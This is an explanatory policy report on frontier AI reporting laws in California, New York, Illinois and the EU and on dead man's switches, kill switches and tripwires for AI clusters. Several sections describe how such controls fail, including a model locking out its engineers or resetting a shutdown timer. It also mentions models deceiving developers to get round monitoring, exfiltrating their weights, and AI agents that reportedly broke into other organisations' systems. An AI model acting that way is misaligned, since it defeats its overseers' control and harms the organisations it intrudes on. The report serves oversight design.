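# Reporting requirements and dead man's switches for frontier AI companies

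## What a reporting duty and a dead man's switch are

A reporting duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to a public body or to the public. For example, a company might have to tell a state agency that an AI model had escaped the company's control. California and the European Union already impose reporting duties on companies that train the most capable AI models. A dead man's switch is a safeguard that acts unless people renew permission in time. It might cut the power to a model's computers if the staff in charge failed to check in. Railways have used dead man's switches for more than a century, but for AI they are still mostly proposals.

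### Frontier developers and what outsiders can see

Both tools concern frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models above a legal threshold of computing power. California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,000 years to perform that many, and ten thousand such chips would need nearly four months.

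Training uses up those operations. The developer's software repeatedly runs huge amounts of data through the model, compares the model's output with a target, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. The final numbers are the model weights. They are stored as computer files, so a thief can copy them, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model.

Under the California law, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, but giving an outside evaluator access does not count. Internal use means the developer runs the model inside the company, whether or not the model has been released. Staff may use the model to write software or run it as an agent, which carries out long tasks with little supervision.

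Internal use is a large part of why outsiders know less about a model than its developer does. The developer chooses the tests, sees the results and keeps the logs, and it can work with a model before anyone else knows the model exists. Customers use the finished product through a chat window, and regulators may know little more than they do. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* calls this a problem of "unknown unknowns", in which a model may be dangerous while the regulator has no meaningful access to it or does not know it exists. In the United States, several large companies have agreed to show the authorities new AI tools before release, the German broadcaster DW reported in July 2026, but the commitment is voluntary. It is also tied to release, whereas one of the OpenAI models behind that month's break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was still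 in testing.

### What a report can contain, and who gets it

"Reporting" covers four distinct kinds of information. Plans are the easiest to publish. A safety framework is a developer's published document on how it assesses and limits severe risks, for instance which capabilities it would treat as dangerous and what precautions would follow. It describes what the developer intends to do, not whether a particular model has crossed a risk threshold. Judging that requires test results, which might cover how much a model helps a novice with a biological weapon, or whether it tries to evade its monitoring.

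An incident is something that has already gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control. Loss of control means that a model acts outside the limits its developer set, in a way the developer did not intend. A near miss is a similar event that happened to do no harm.

Near misses are easy to undervalue. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes one from 26 September 1983, when Soviet early-warning satellites signalled several missile launches from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, checked for visual confirmation, judged the alarm false and reported that judgement up the chain of command. Nobody was hurt, so a register of harms would have omitted the incident, even though the Soviet command badly needed to know that its satellites could raise false alarms. Podvig adds that documents on Soviet nuclear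 accidents are virtually nonexistent and that most of what historians know comes from memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews.

Who receives each kind of information is a separate choice. California splits it between the public, the state's Office of Emergency Services and the legislature:

| | The public | Office of Emergency Services | State legislators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans and safety frameworks | The framework, minus redactions | The public version | The public version |
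| Test results and capabilities | Summaries, by the time a new model goes out | Also confidential summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | The public summaries |
| Incidents | No right to see the reports | A report on every "critical safety incident" | Anonymised, aggregated information each year from 2027, and single reports if officials forward them |
| Near misses | Nothing | Only cases of a model deceiving its developer to get round controls | The same yearly information |

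Only large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must provide the framework and the risk summaries. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Confidentiality keeps detailed accounts of security holes from intruders who could exploit them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the Office has learned.

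The bottom row is thin because the law narrowly defines a critical safety incident, its term for an event that a developer must report. Three of the four types require actual harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights and no harm followed, the developer would not have to tell the state under this law. The fourth type covers a model that uses deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

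### From the rail cab to the Dead Hand

Steam locomotives carried a fireman, who could usually stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trains needed no fireman, so the driver was alone in the cab. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* traces the dead man's handle to this change, at the end of the nineteenth century. The driver held down a flat, spring-loaded knob on top of the controller to keep the train running. If he let go, the current cut out and the brakes came on. The inventor Granville Woods patented a "Dead Man's Handle" of this kind, according to New York Transit Museum's *Granville T. Woods*.

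Railway managers saw the dead man's switch as a replacement for a person. Time magazine reported that the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy Railroad had agreed in 1927 to put two men in the cab of every ordinary locomotive, but had no such agreement for its new diesels. The railroad hired one engineer for each diesel and installed the "dead man's control" in place of the second man.

The name was already in use on the London Underground by 1920. A writer in *The Times*, quoted in New Zealand's Lyttelton Times (1920), presumed that it referred to a driver who "dies or faints at his post". The same writer described what would now be called a false trip, a shutdown caused by a missed renewal or a fault when nothing dangerous has happened. The spring was so strong that the knob rose if the driver relaxed his hand even slightly. More than one volunteer driver let this happen during a rail strike, and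 the train stopped with a jerk that threw passengers out of their seats. It could not start again until the pumps had restored the air pressure.

The opposite failure, in which the switch doesn't trigger when it should, is worse. At Waterfall, south of Sydney, a train driver had a heart attack in January 2003, and his slumped body kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve at high speed, killing seven people, including the driver. The switch detected pressure on the pedal, which doesn't guarantee that the driver is awake. Drivers of modern trains therefore have to perform an action every so often, such as releasing the pedal and pressing it again when a buzzer sounds.

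US rail regulations, set out in FindLaw's *Automated monitoring*, require a device of this type, called an alerter, in newer locomotives on many passenger routes. It applies the brakes if the operator does not respond. The railroad sets the timing, taking into account train speed and the signal system, but it must document its reasons and show them to the federal regulator on request. If the alerter fails en route, the railroad must either put a second qualified person in the cab or keep the engineer in constant contact with another crew member, which in effect restores the fireman's role. For AI, the equivalent of the alerter's timing is the renewal interval, the longest time a system may run between renewals.

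The other precedent that writers on AI often cite is the Soviet Perimeter system of the mid-1980s, known in the West as the Dead Hand. It was meant to guarantee a retaliatory missile launch even if an attack had destroyed the normal chain of command (Ryabikhin, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*, 2019). A Russian general confirmed in 2011 that it still existed and was on duty. The railway switch stops the train when the driver goes silent, whereas silence from the Soviet leadership would have helped to start a nuclear strike. Engineers call the railway type fail-safe and the nuclear type fail-deadly. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treats Perimeter as a warning about automatic commitments, because there would have been little chance to override it once it had triggered.

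That account makes the system more automatic than it seems to have been. Podvig describes a reserve command post that could issue a launch order only if the leadership had already sent a preliminary command. The post also needed confirmation of nuclear explosions and of the loss of both the leadership and the central command post. Soviet officials discussed a fully automatic mode in the 1980s, but it lacked support from top leaders, and the documents Podvig cites show that the system never operated that way. Somebody in the chain would still have had to assess the situation and decide, so on a strict reading the system was not quite a dead man's switch.

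### A control room that stops answering

The AI literature uses the word "switch" loosely. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) defines a kill switch as a device that immediately halts a running system once activated, and counts dead-man's controls as one example. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) uses "Off Switch" much more broadly, for the technical, legal and institutional means of halting frontier AI development worldwide on demand.

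Narrower definitions make it easier to compare designs. A kill switch stops a system only when someone decides to use it. A tripwire acts when it detects a specified warning sign; *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) describes this as monitoring an AI for dangerous "thoughts" or actions. The forum post *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* explains that a dead man's switch always fires unless everything goes as planned, while a tripwire may never fire because its conditions may never occur.

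Suppose a frontier developer runs a new model overnight on a cluster, several thousand AI chips wired together in one building. At two in the morning, the two engineers on shift stop answering. Nobody outside the building can tell whether they are ill, the phone network is down, or an intruder (conceivably the model itself) has locked them out of their accounts.

If the cluster has only a kill switch, it keeps running until somebody else with the authority to act notices the silence and decides, on very little information, to throw away a night's work. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. The difficulty lies with the people, and *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which discusses the July incident at OpenAI, raises the questions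 of who holds the switch, who decides to use it and who is accountable if it isn't used.

A tripwire stops the cluster only when it detects something its designers thought to watch for. For example, if the software monitors for weights leaving the building, it stops the cluster when the model starts copying them out. But the cluster keeps running if the model does something nobody put on the list, even if the engineers have gone silent.

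For a dead man's switch on the cluster, the forum post suggests a mechanical timer that controls an electric switch on the power supply and opens the circuit if no human resets it. If the engineers last reset the timer at midnight and the renewal interval is six hours, the cluster loses power at six in the morning, whatever the reason for the silence. Nobody has to detect or decide anything. The shutdown still comes four hours after the silence began, which may be ample time for harm. If a dead phone line caused the silence, the shutdown is a false trip. And if the intruder can reset the timer, the switch can fail as it did on the train at Waterfall, where the pedal stayed down though nobody was fit to drive.

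A shorter interval between signals leaves less time for harm but makes false trips more likely. Proposed intervals vary widely. The forum post gives one week as an example, while Mark Nitzberg of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley describes to Hall a signal that would have to arrive every minute. A switch can also fire without cutting all power. The post suggests leaving on the minimum power needed to avoid damaging the weights, and many spacecraft enter a protective "safe mode" when they have received no valid command for a set time.

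The designs can overlap. A tripwire becomes a dead man's switch if "no answer from the operators for six hours" is added to its list of warning signs. Conversely, one of the forum post's examples of a dead man's switch is a tripwire, because it cuts off users' access after enough warning indicators appear.

### Where reports and switches meet

A reporting duty and a dead man's switch might each make up for a weakness in the other. A report gives someone the chance to act, but an agency that receives an alarming report may do nothing or have no power to act. A dead man's switch takes effect when nobody acts. If a timer shuts down a cluster, though, the shutdown gives no clue to what went wrong, and somebody will have to find out before switching the cluster back on.

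A reporting duty and a dead man's switch can be combined so that a missed report triggers the switch. California already requires large developers to send regular summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. A company that skipped one could face a civil penalty, but its models would keep running. A legislature could instead make permission to run a model expire unless the summary arrived. This would catch a company that failed to report, but not one that filed an inaccurate summary on time.

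A dead man's switch for AI could be part of a company's own operations, the law, or the chips. A company can add a timer to its cluster or remove it without anyone's permission. A law can make licences expire on a fixed date unless a regulator renews them. Such a law binds every company it covers, but an expired licence does not by itself stop a machine. With Nitzberg's signal, each data-centre chip would operate only while it kept receiving a message "from the authorities". A related scheme, offline licensing, would let a chip do a limited amount of work before it needed a new licence.

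People who accept these definitions still disagree about what to require. Some would rely on reports because they think authorities and the public, once informed, can put pressure on a developer without controlling a switch. SB 53 follows that approach.

Others would add a power to order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order top AI companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous. It would also make those companies report incidents and build the technical means to comply with orders, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Lieu wants the federal government to have "the clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Ted Lieu's office, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill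 switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). In mid-September the bill was still in committee.

A third position is that permission to run should lapse unless someone renews it, so that stopping does not depend on an official making a hard decision in time. The forum post argues for this in both hardware and governance. Nitzberg's chip signal is the most concrete version.

The last position rejects compulsory switches. Hale (2026) reports in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the British government turned down calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. Some sceptics don't go that far. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier (2026) objects that lawmakers have left it unclear who would activate the switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, whom Hall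 interviewed, calls the metaphor of a single switch "reductive" because AI runs on interconnected technologies.

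## The reporting duties in law: California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

The United States imposed a federal reporting duty on frontier developers before any state imposed its own. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Commerce Department what it was training or planned to train, how it protected the model weights, and how the model had performed when testers tried to elicit dangerous behaviour. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners of very large chip clusters had to report those too.

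In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring companies to report each quarter any training run above the threshold that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The department would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. After its first report, a company with nothing new would have had to confirm that in later quarters, so the department could not have mistaken a missing report for an uneventful quarter. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the department never finalized the rule.

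The federal order is no longer in force, but three states have since written its 10^26 threshold into law. They did not keep its requirement for advance notice. The order covered training runs that a company was only planning, whereas the state laws mostly require information when a developer releases a model, assesses its risks or discovers an incident.

### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Much of the law depends on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's copy of the text defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help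 with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The cyberattack condition leaves a gap, because a billion-dollar attack in which a human hacker closely directed the model would not fit the definition.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, including the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also say how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, and they must follow the safety framework they publish. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, but the company still writes the framework and can change it at any time, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

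Developers file incident reports with the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a secure portal, which also accepts reports from members of the public and is described on the agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The law does not require an analysis of the cause.

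Employees can report concerns directly to the authorities. The strongest protection is for staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may approach the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The company may not retaliate against them or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows in court that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. Other employees have narrower protection. According to Kodama and Chen's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (2026), California's general whistleblower law covers anyone working in the state who reports a suspected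 breach of SB 53.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and concealed an incident would be breaking the law but would not face this penalty.

### New York and Illinois

Governor Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The legislature then replaced the text, and the new version became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session*, 2026). The new version adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier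 AI Models*. It also copies California's definition of a critical safety incident word for word, so neither state's incident reporting rule covers a theft of weights that hurts nobody.

New York will receive reports of qualifying incidents sooner. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, or of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has. Without the second trigger, a company could delay its report by delaying the conclusion of its internal investigation, which can take weeks.

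Under New York's RAISE Act, reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike California's agency, this office can write rules that add to the reporting requirements, including rules about what a developer must supply after an incident. New York could therefore fix some gaps without new legislation. The act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on the state's general labour law. Penalties, which again apply only to large developers, can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

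One clause of the New York act looks a little like a dead man's switch, because a company's permission to operate lapses, on paper, unless it renews a disclosure statement. From 1 January 2027, when the act takes effect, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement on file. The statement names the company's owners and three contact people, but contains nothing about whether the model is safe. The company must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. A company that misses the date faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, but the act does not provide for switching anything off.

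Illinois has a similar registration, renewed every year. Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law and the first to require outside audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The enrolled text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, again follows California on who is covered, what a developer must publish and what counts as an incident. It has New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties, and whistleblower protections close to California's. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

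The main new requirement is an annual audit. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, then reports on whether the company has substantially complied and how good its internal controls are. Within 30 days, the company must publish a redacted version of the report and send the same version to the state, so the auditor may know more than state officials do.

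The audit covers only the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal-use risk. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor would come across it only indirectly, by checking whether the company followed its own published procedure for identifying and responding to incidents.

### The European Union's Act and Code

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models (the companies that develop the models and place them on the market) to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act doesn't set a number of days. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply.

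The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk", and so falls under Article 55, if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The duties apply to any company with such a model on the EU market, wherever it has its headquarters. The experts who chaired the drafting had assumed that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the relevant part of the Code, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years.

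OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter, but Meta declined. Kodama and Chen stress that a company that declines is still bound by the Act and must show by other adequate means that it complies. It can also expect more requests for information from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, because the office knows less about its methods.

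A signatory's main document is the Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must justify the company's judgement that the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold. It must also contain all the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation, so the regulator can see what the model did without relying on the company's description. A company acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version first.

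The public sees far less than the AI Office does. Signatories publish a summary of the framework and the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove commercially sensitive material.

The Code sets four deadlines for reporting incidents, depending on the type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes the theft of model weights or a model's self-exfiltration. It has 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The deadline runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, and the company must report even if it only suspects a causal link with reasonable likelihood.

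Companies thus have longer to report a death than to report stolen model weights. The difference makes sense because linking a death to a chatbot's output may take some time, while a company can usually tell quite soon that its weights have been stolen.

The first report covers what happened, who was harmed and what the company is doing about it. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks, and a final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The American laws almost entirely leave out near misses. Under the Code, a near miss does not trigger an incident report on its own, but it can oblige a company to update its Model Report, and a serious incident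 report should include data on near misses that may be connected to the incident.

Signatories promise not to retaliate against employees who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has made that promise legally binding for staff whose contracts are under EU law. The AI Office also runs an online reporting tool. An engineer in San Francisco on a Californian contract would normally have to rely on California's protections.

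### Models in internal use

California, New York and Illinois require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, which the EU does not. Under SB 53, these summaries cover "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. A Californian developer can replace the three-month schedule with another reasonable one by informing the office in writing, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change.

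The words "any assessment" weaken this duty, because a company must summarise only the assessments it has carried out, and the clause does not itself require it to carry one out. That requirement comes indirectly from the safety framework, which must describe how the company assesses and manages the risks of internal use, including the risk of a model getting round its oversight. The company must then do what its framework describes, but a vague framework would produce few assessments and so little to summarise. SB 53 also sets no minimum contents for the summary and gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment.

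The EU's duties before release are mostly about preparation. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that it will. A Code signatory must have a confirmed safety framework within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. During development, the signatory runs lighter tests at points it has chosen in advance, for instance after a certain amount of training, and shares the results only if the AI Office asks for them. The full Model Report is due only at release.

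The AI Office is better informed after a model's release. A signatory must update the report if something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable, and must give the AI Office the new version within five business days of approving it. For its most capable models on the market, it must generally update the report at least every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

A developer might finish a model in March, use it to write the company's software, and release it in September. California could receive two summaries of the risks before the release, if the company had assessed them. The AI Office should know from the threshold notice that the model exists. It might also know something about the company's plans, because the Model Report for an earlier model must outline how the company intends to develop that model over the next six months and how more advanced models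 may differ. But it would not receive the new model's test results, or a description of how the company had been using the model, until September. If the company never put the model on the market, it would not have to submit a Model Report for it.

EU law is less clear about incidents during internal use. Recital 115, in the Act's preamble, refers to serious incidents caused by a model's "development or use", and the Code covers a model's entire life. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company whose unreleased model escaped from a test could therefore argue that the reporting duty had not yet begun.

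### Deadlines, penalties and a stolen model

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Incident report | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, by type of harm |
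| Incident with imminent risk to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Follow-up on an incident | Optional | Optional, unless the office makes a rule | Optional | Every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution |
| Report on a new model | By release | By release | By release | By release, then usually every six months for the most capable models |
| Summary of internal-use risk | Every three months, or the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or a schedule the agency accepts | None |
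| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The penalties differ more than the deadlines do. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, a 3% fine in the European Union would be $1.5 billion, while the penalty for a single violation in California is at most $1 million. That would hardly matter to a company of that size, but a lawsuit by the attorney general would bring publicity and might force it to hand over documents.

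To see how the deadlines work together, suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and sells a model in Europe and the United States. On Monday 7 December 2026, its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. There is no sign that anybody has been hurt.

The company must give the AI Office a first report within five days, by Saturday 12 December. The Code specifies business days for some other deadlines but not for this one. The report must include the date of the theft as best the company knows it, the chain of events, the model involved and the company's response. If the company files on the Saturday and the matter is still unresolved, its next update is due by 9 January.

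The company does not have to report the theft to California's Office of Emergency Services, because the theft has done no harm so far. The 24-hour rule doesn't apply either, because it covers critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, and this theft is not yet one. The company could report voluntarily. A member of its risk staff who saw a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe could also lawfully report it to the attorney general.

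Suppose the company learns on the same Monday that the thieves have used the model in an attack that injured someone. It would have 15 days, until Tuesday 22 December, to tell the Office of Emergency Services. If more injuries looked imminent, it would have to alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday 8 December.

If the "intruder" turned out to be the model itself, and its deception of the company met SB 53's conditions, the 15-day deadline would also apply, even if nobody was hurt. In Europe the deadline would still be five days, because the Code treats theft by the model the same as theft by an outsider.

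The company would not have to report any of these cases to New York or Illinois, because their laws are not yet in effect. If it discovered the theft four weeks later, at nine o'clock on Monday 4 January 2027, and the theft had injured someone, both states would require a report by nine on Thursday 7 January. None of the three states would require a report of a theft that hurt nobody, even then.

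A developer that had not signed the Code would have less certain duties in Europe. It would have to report any serious incident to the AI Office without undue delay. But the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or the disruption of critical infrastructure, and does not mention stolen weights. It is unclear whether the theft of weights alone would count.

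### What authorities can enforce in December 2026

As of early December 2026, California's SB 53 is the only one of the three state laws that a court can enforce. The state's attorney general can seek penalties when a company fails to file a report, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. New York's law and most of Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's framework and audit duties begin later, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. California's legislators are due their first anonymised summary of incidents the same day, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All of this could change if Congress passes one of the federal bills that would displace the state laws, and SB 53 expressly gives way where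 federal law overrides it.

The EU's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) presents this delay as time for companies to prepare. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can fine a company for refusing to provide information or access to a model, as well as for breaking the underlying duties. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in September: "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall would remove a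 model from the European market but would not stop the developer from running it on its own computers in another country.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after gaining the power to do so, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By mid-October it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and lawyers were disputing whether the Act applied to these cases (Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The dispute matters for every duty described here, because if research before release falls outside the Act, so do many of the incidents a regulator would most want to hear about.

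Staffing may limit the Commission as much as the law does. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had asked for an AI safety unit of 100. Reading a Model Report properly means going through test results and output samples for every risk it covers, and several companies may release models in the same month.

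### South Korea and China

Other countries also have binding duties, though few are aimed at the same events. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies whose AI systems used at least 10^26 operations in training must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A company that defies a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000, but the government promised not to impose any fines for at least a year. China has no computing threshold. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities before a company launches a public service that could influence public opinion. Since November 2025, separate rules on cybersecurity incidents have required network operators of every kind to report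 serious ones quickly, generally within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Those rules were not written for a model that escapes its developer's control, but they would require a Chinese AI company to report a serious break-in within hours. California allows 15 days and requires a report only if the break-in has hurt somebody.

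## The case for relying on mandatory reporting, and the objections to it

Many people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI supported SB 53 despite the gaps in its reporting rules. They think governments must find out what frontier models can do before they can regulate them sensibly, and that requiring companies to report is a cheap way to find out.

### Rules for risks that nobody can describe yet

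In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei explains why his company, Anthropic, took this view. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic expected that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon or act dangerously on its own, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. Amodei argues that detailed rules written then could easily have created pointless compliance work while missing the worst risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that legislators could later use the evidence to write narrower rules.

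Waiting for evidence is also risky. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a draft of the bill, quotes the International AI Safety Report on this "evidence dilemma". Early measures may prove useless, but by the time the evidence is strong it may be too late for any measure to work. A reporting duty lets governments act early without committing to much.

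Mandatory reporting also burdens companies less than the alternatives. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have made developers adopt safety protocols before training, hire outside auditors and answer to a new state board. SB 53, by contrast, sets no standard for how safe a model must be, and a company can release a model on the day it publishes the required report. Under a licensing system, the company would have to wait for an official to approve the release.

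Under a disclosure rule, the company still makes its own decisions, but customers, rivals and legislators learn about them and can respond. The working group that Newsom convened after the veto cited the tobacco industry as a warning. Cigarette makers hid what they knew about smoking and lung cancer, so nobody outside the companies could respond to their research. A law can also make published promises enforceable, as SB 53 does with safety frameworks.

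The other benefit of mandatory reporting is early warning. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote, in a document quoted by the committee, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A health agency or a seller of synthetic DNA could use such a warning to prepare for the next model. OpenAI gave this warning voluntarily, and a legal duty is meant to make companies that would rather keep quiet do the same.

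### The 2024 scheme for dividing up the information

Competitors and criminals could exploit much of the information that a regulator needs. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) tries to solve this problem by sorting the information according to who may see it. Several of its ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, and others at universities and policy institutes.

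| Category | What the developer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs, computing power, data, model design, how customers use the model | Government only |
| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests, incidents, near misses, evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |
| Mitigations | Safeguards, monitoring, security standards, staff screening, and cases where these failed | Government, other participating developers, independent experts |

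Suppose a developer finds that its model can write new and effective malware. It records the finding and sends the government a full account, which might include the training data, the hardware and the location of the data centre. Other developers and the outside experts receive the test results and a description of the malware, but nothing about how the company built the model. They may not learn which company it was, because the scheme lets developers report to their peers anonymously, though government bodies with good enough security would see the name. The other developers can then test their own models for the same ability, while officials, advised by the experts, decide whether to order further tests or change policy.

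Developers receive reports only if they also contribute them. This gives them a reason to join and stops them from learning from others' accidents while hiding their own. The experts don't have to contribute anything, but they need relevant knowledge and very good information security.

Kolt and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their scheme. Some information is both relevant to safety and commercially sensitive. For example, other developers should see a new technique for making a model follow instructions because it is a safety measure, but the technique also makes the product better, which is a reason to keep it from them. Anonymity may also fail, since a reader could guess the company from the tests it ran. The scheme leaves open whether a company should report a set number of weeks before release or when a model reaches some level of capability. It also depends on agencies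 that can keep secrets, understand what they read, and act on it impartially, and Kolt and colleagues say governments still need to build this capacity.

Much of the reporting to governments has since become law, most fully in the EU's Code of Practice. The American state laws largely leave out advance notice of training runs and reports of near misses.

The proposed exchange of information between developers has not become law. Confidential reports go to officials in California, New York, Illinois and Brussels, and rival companies learn only what becomes public. Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents, but they will check one company's compliance, whereas the scheme's experts would look for dangers across the industry.

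### Who backed the transparency laws

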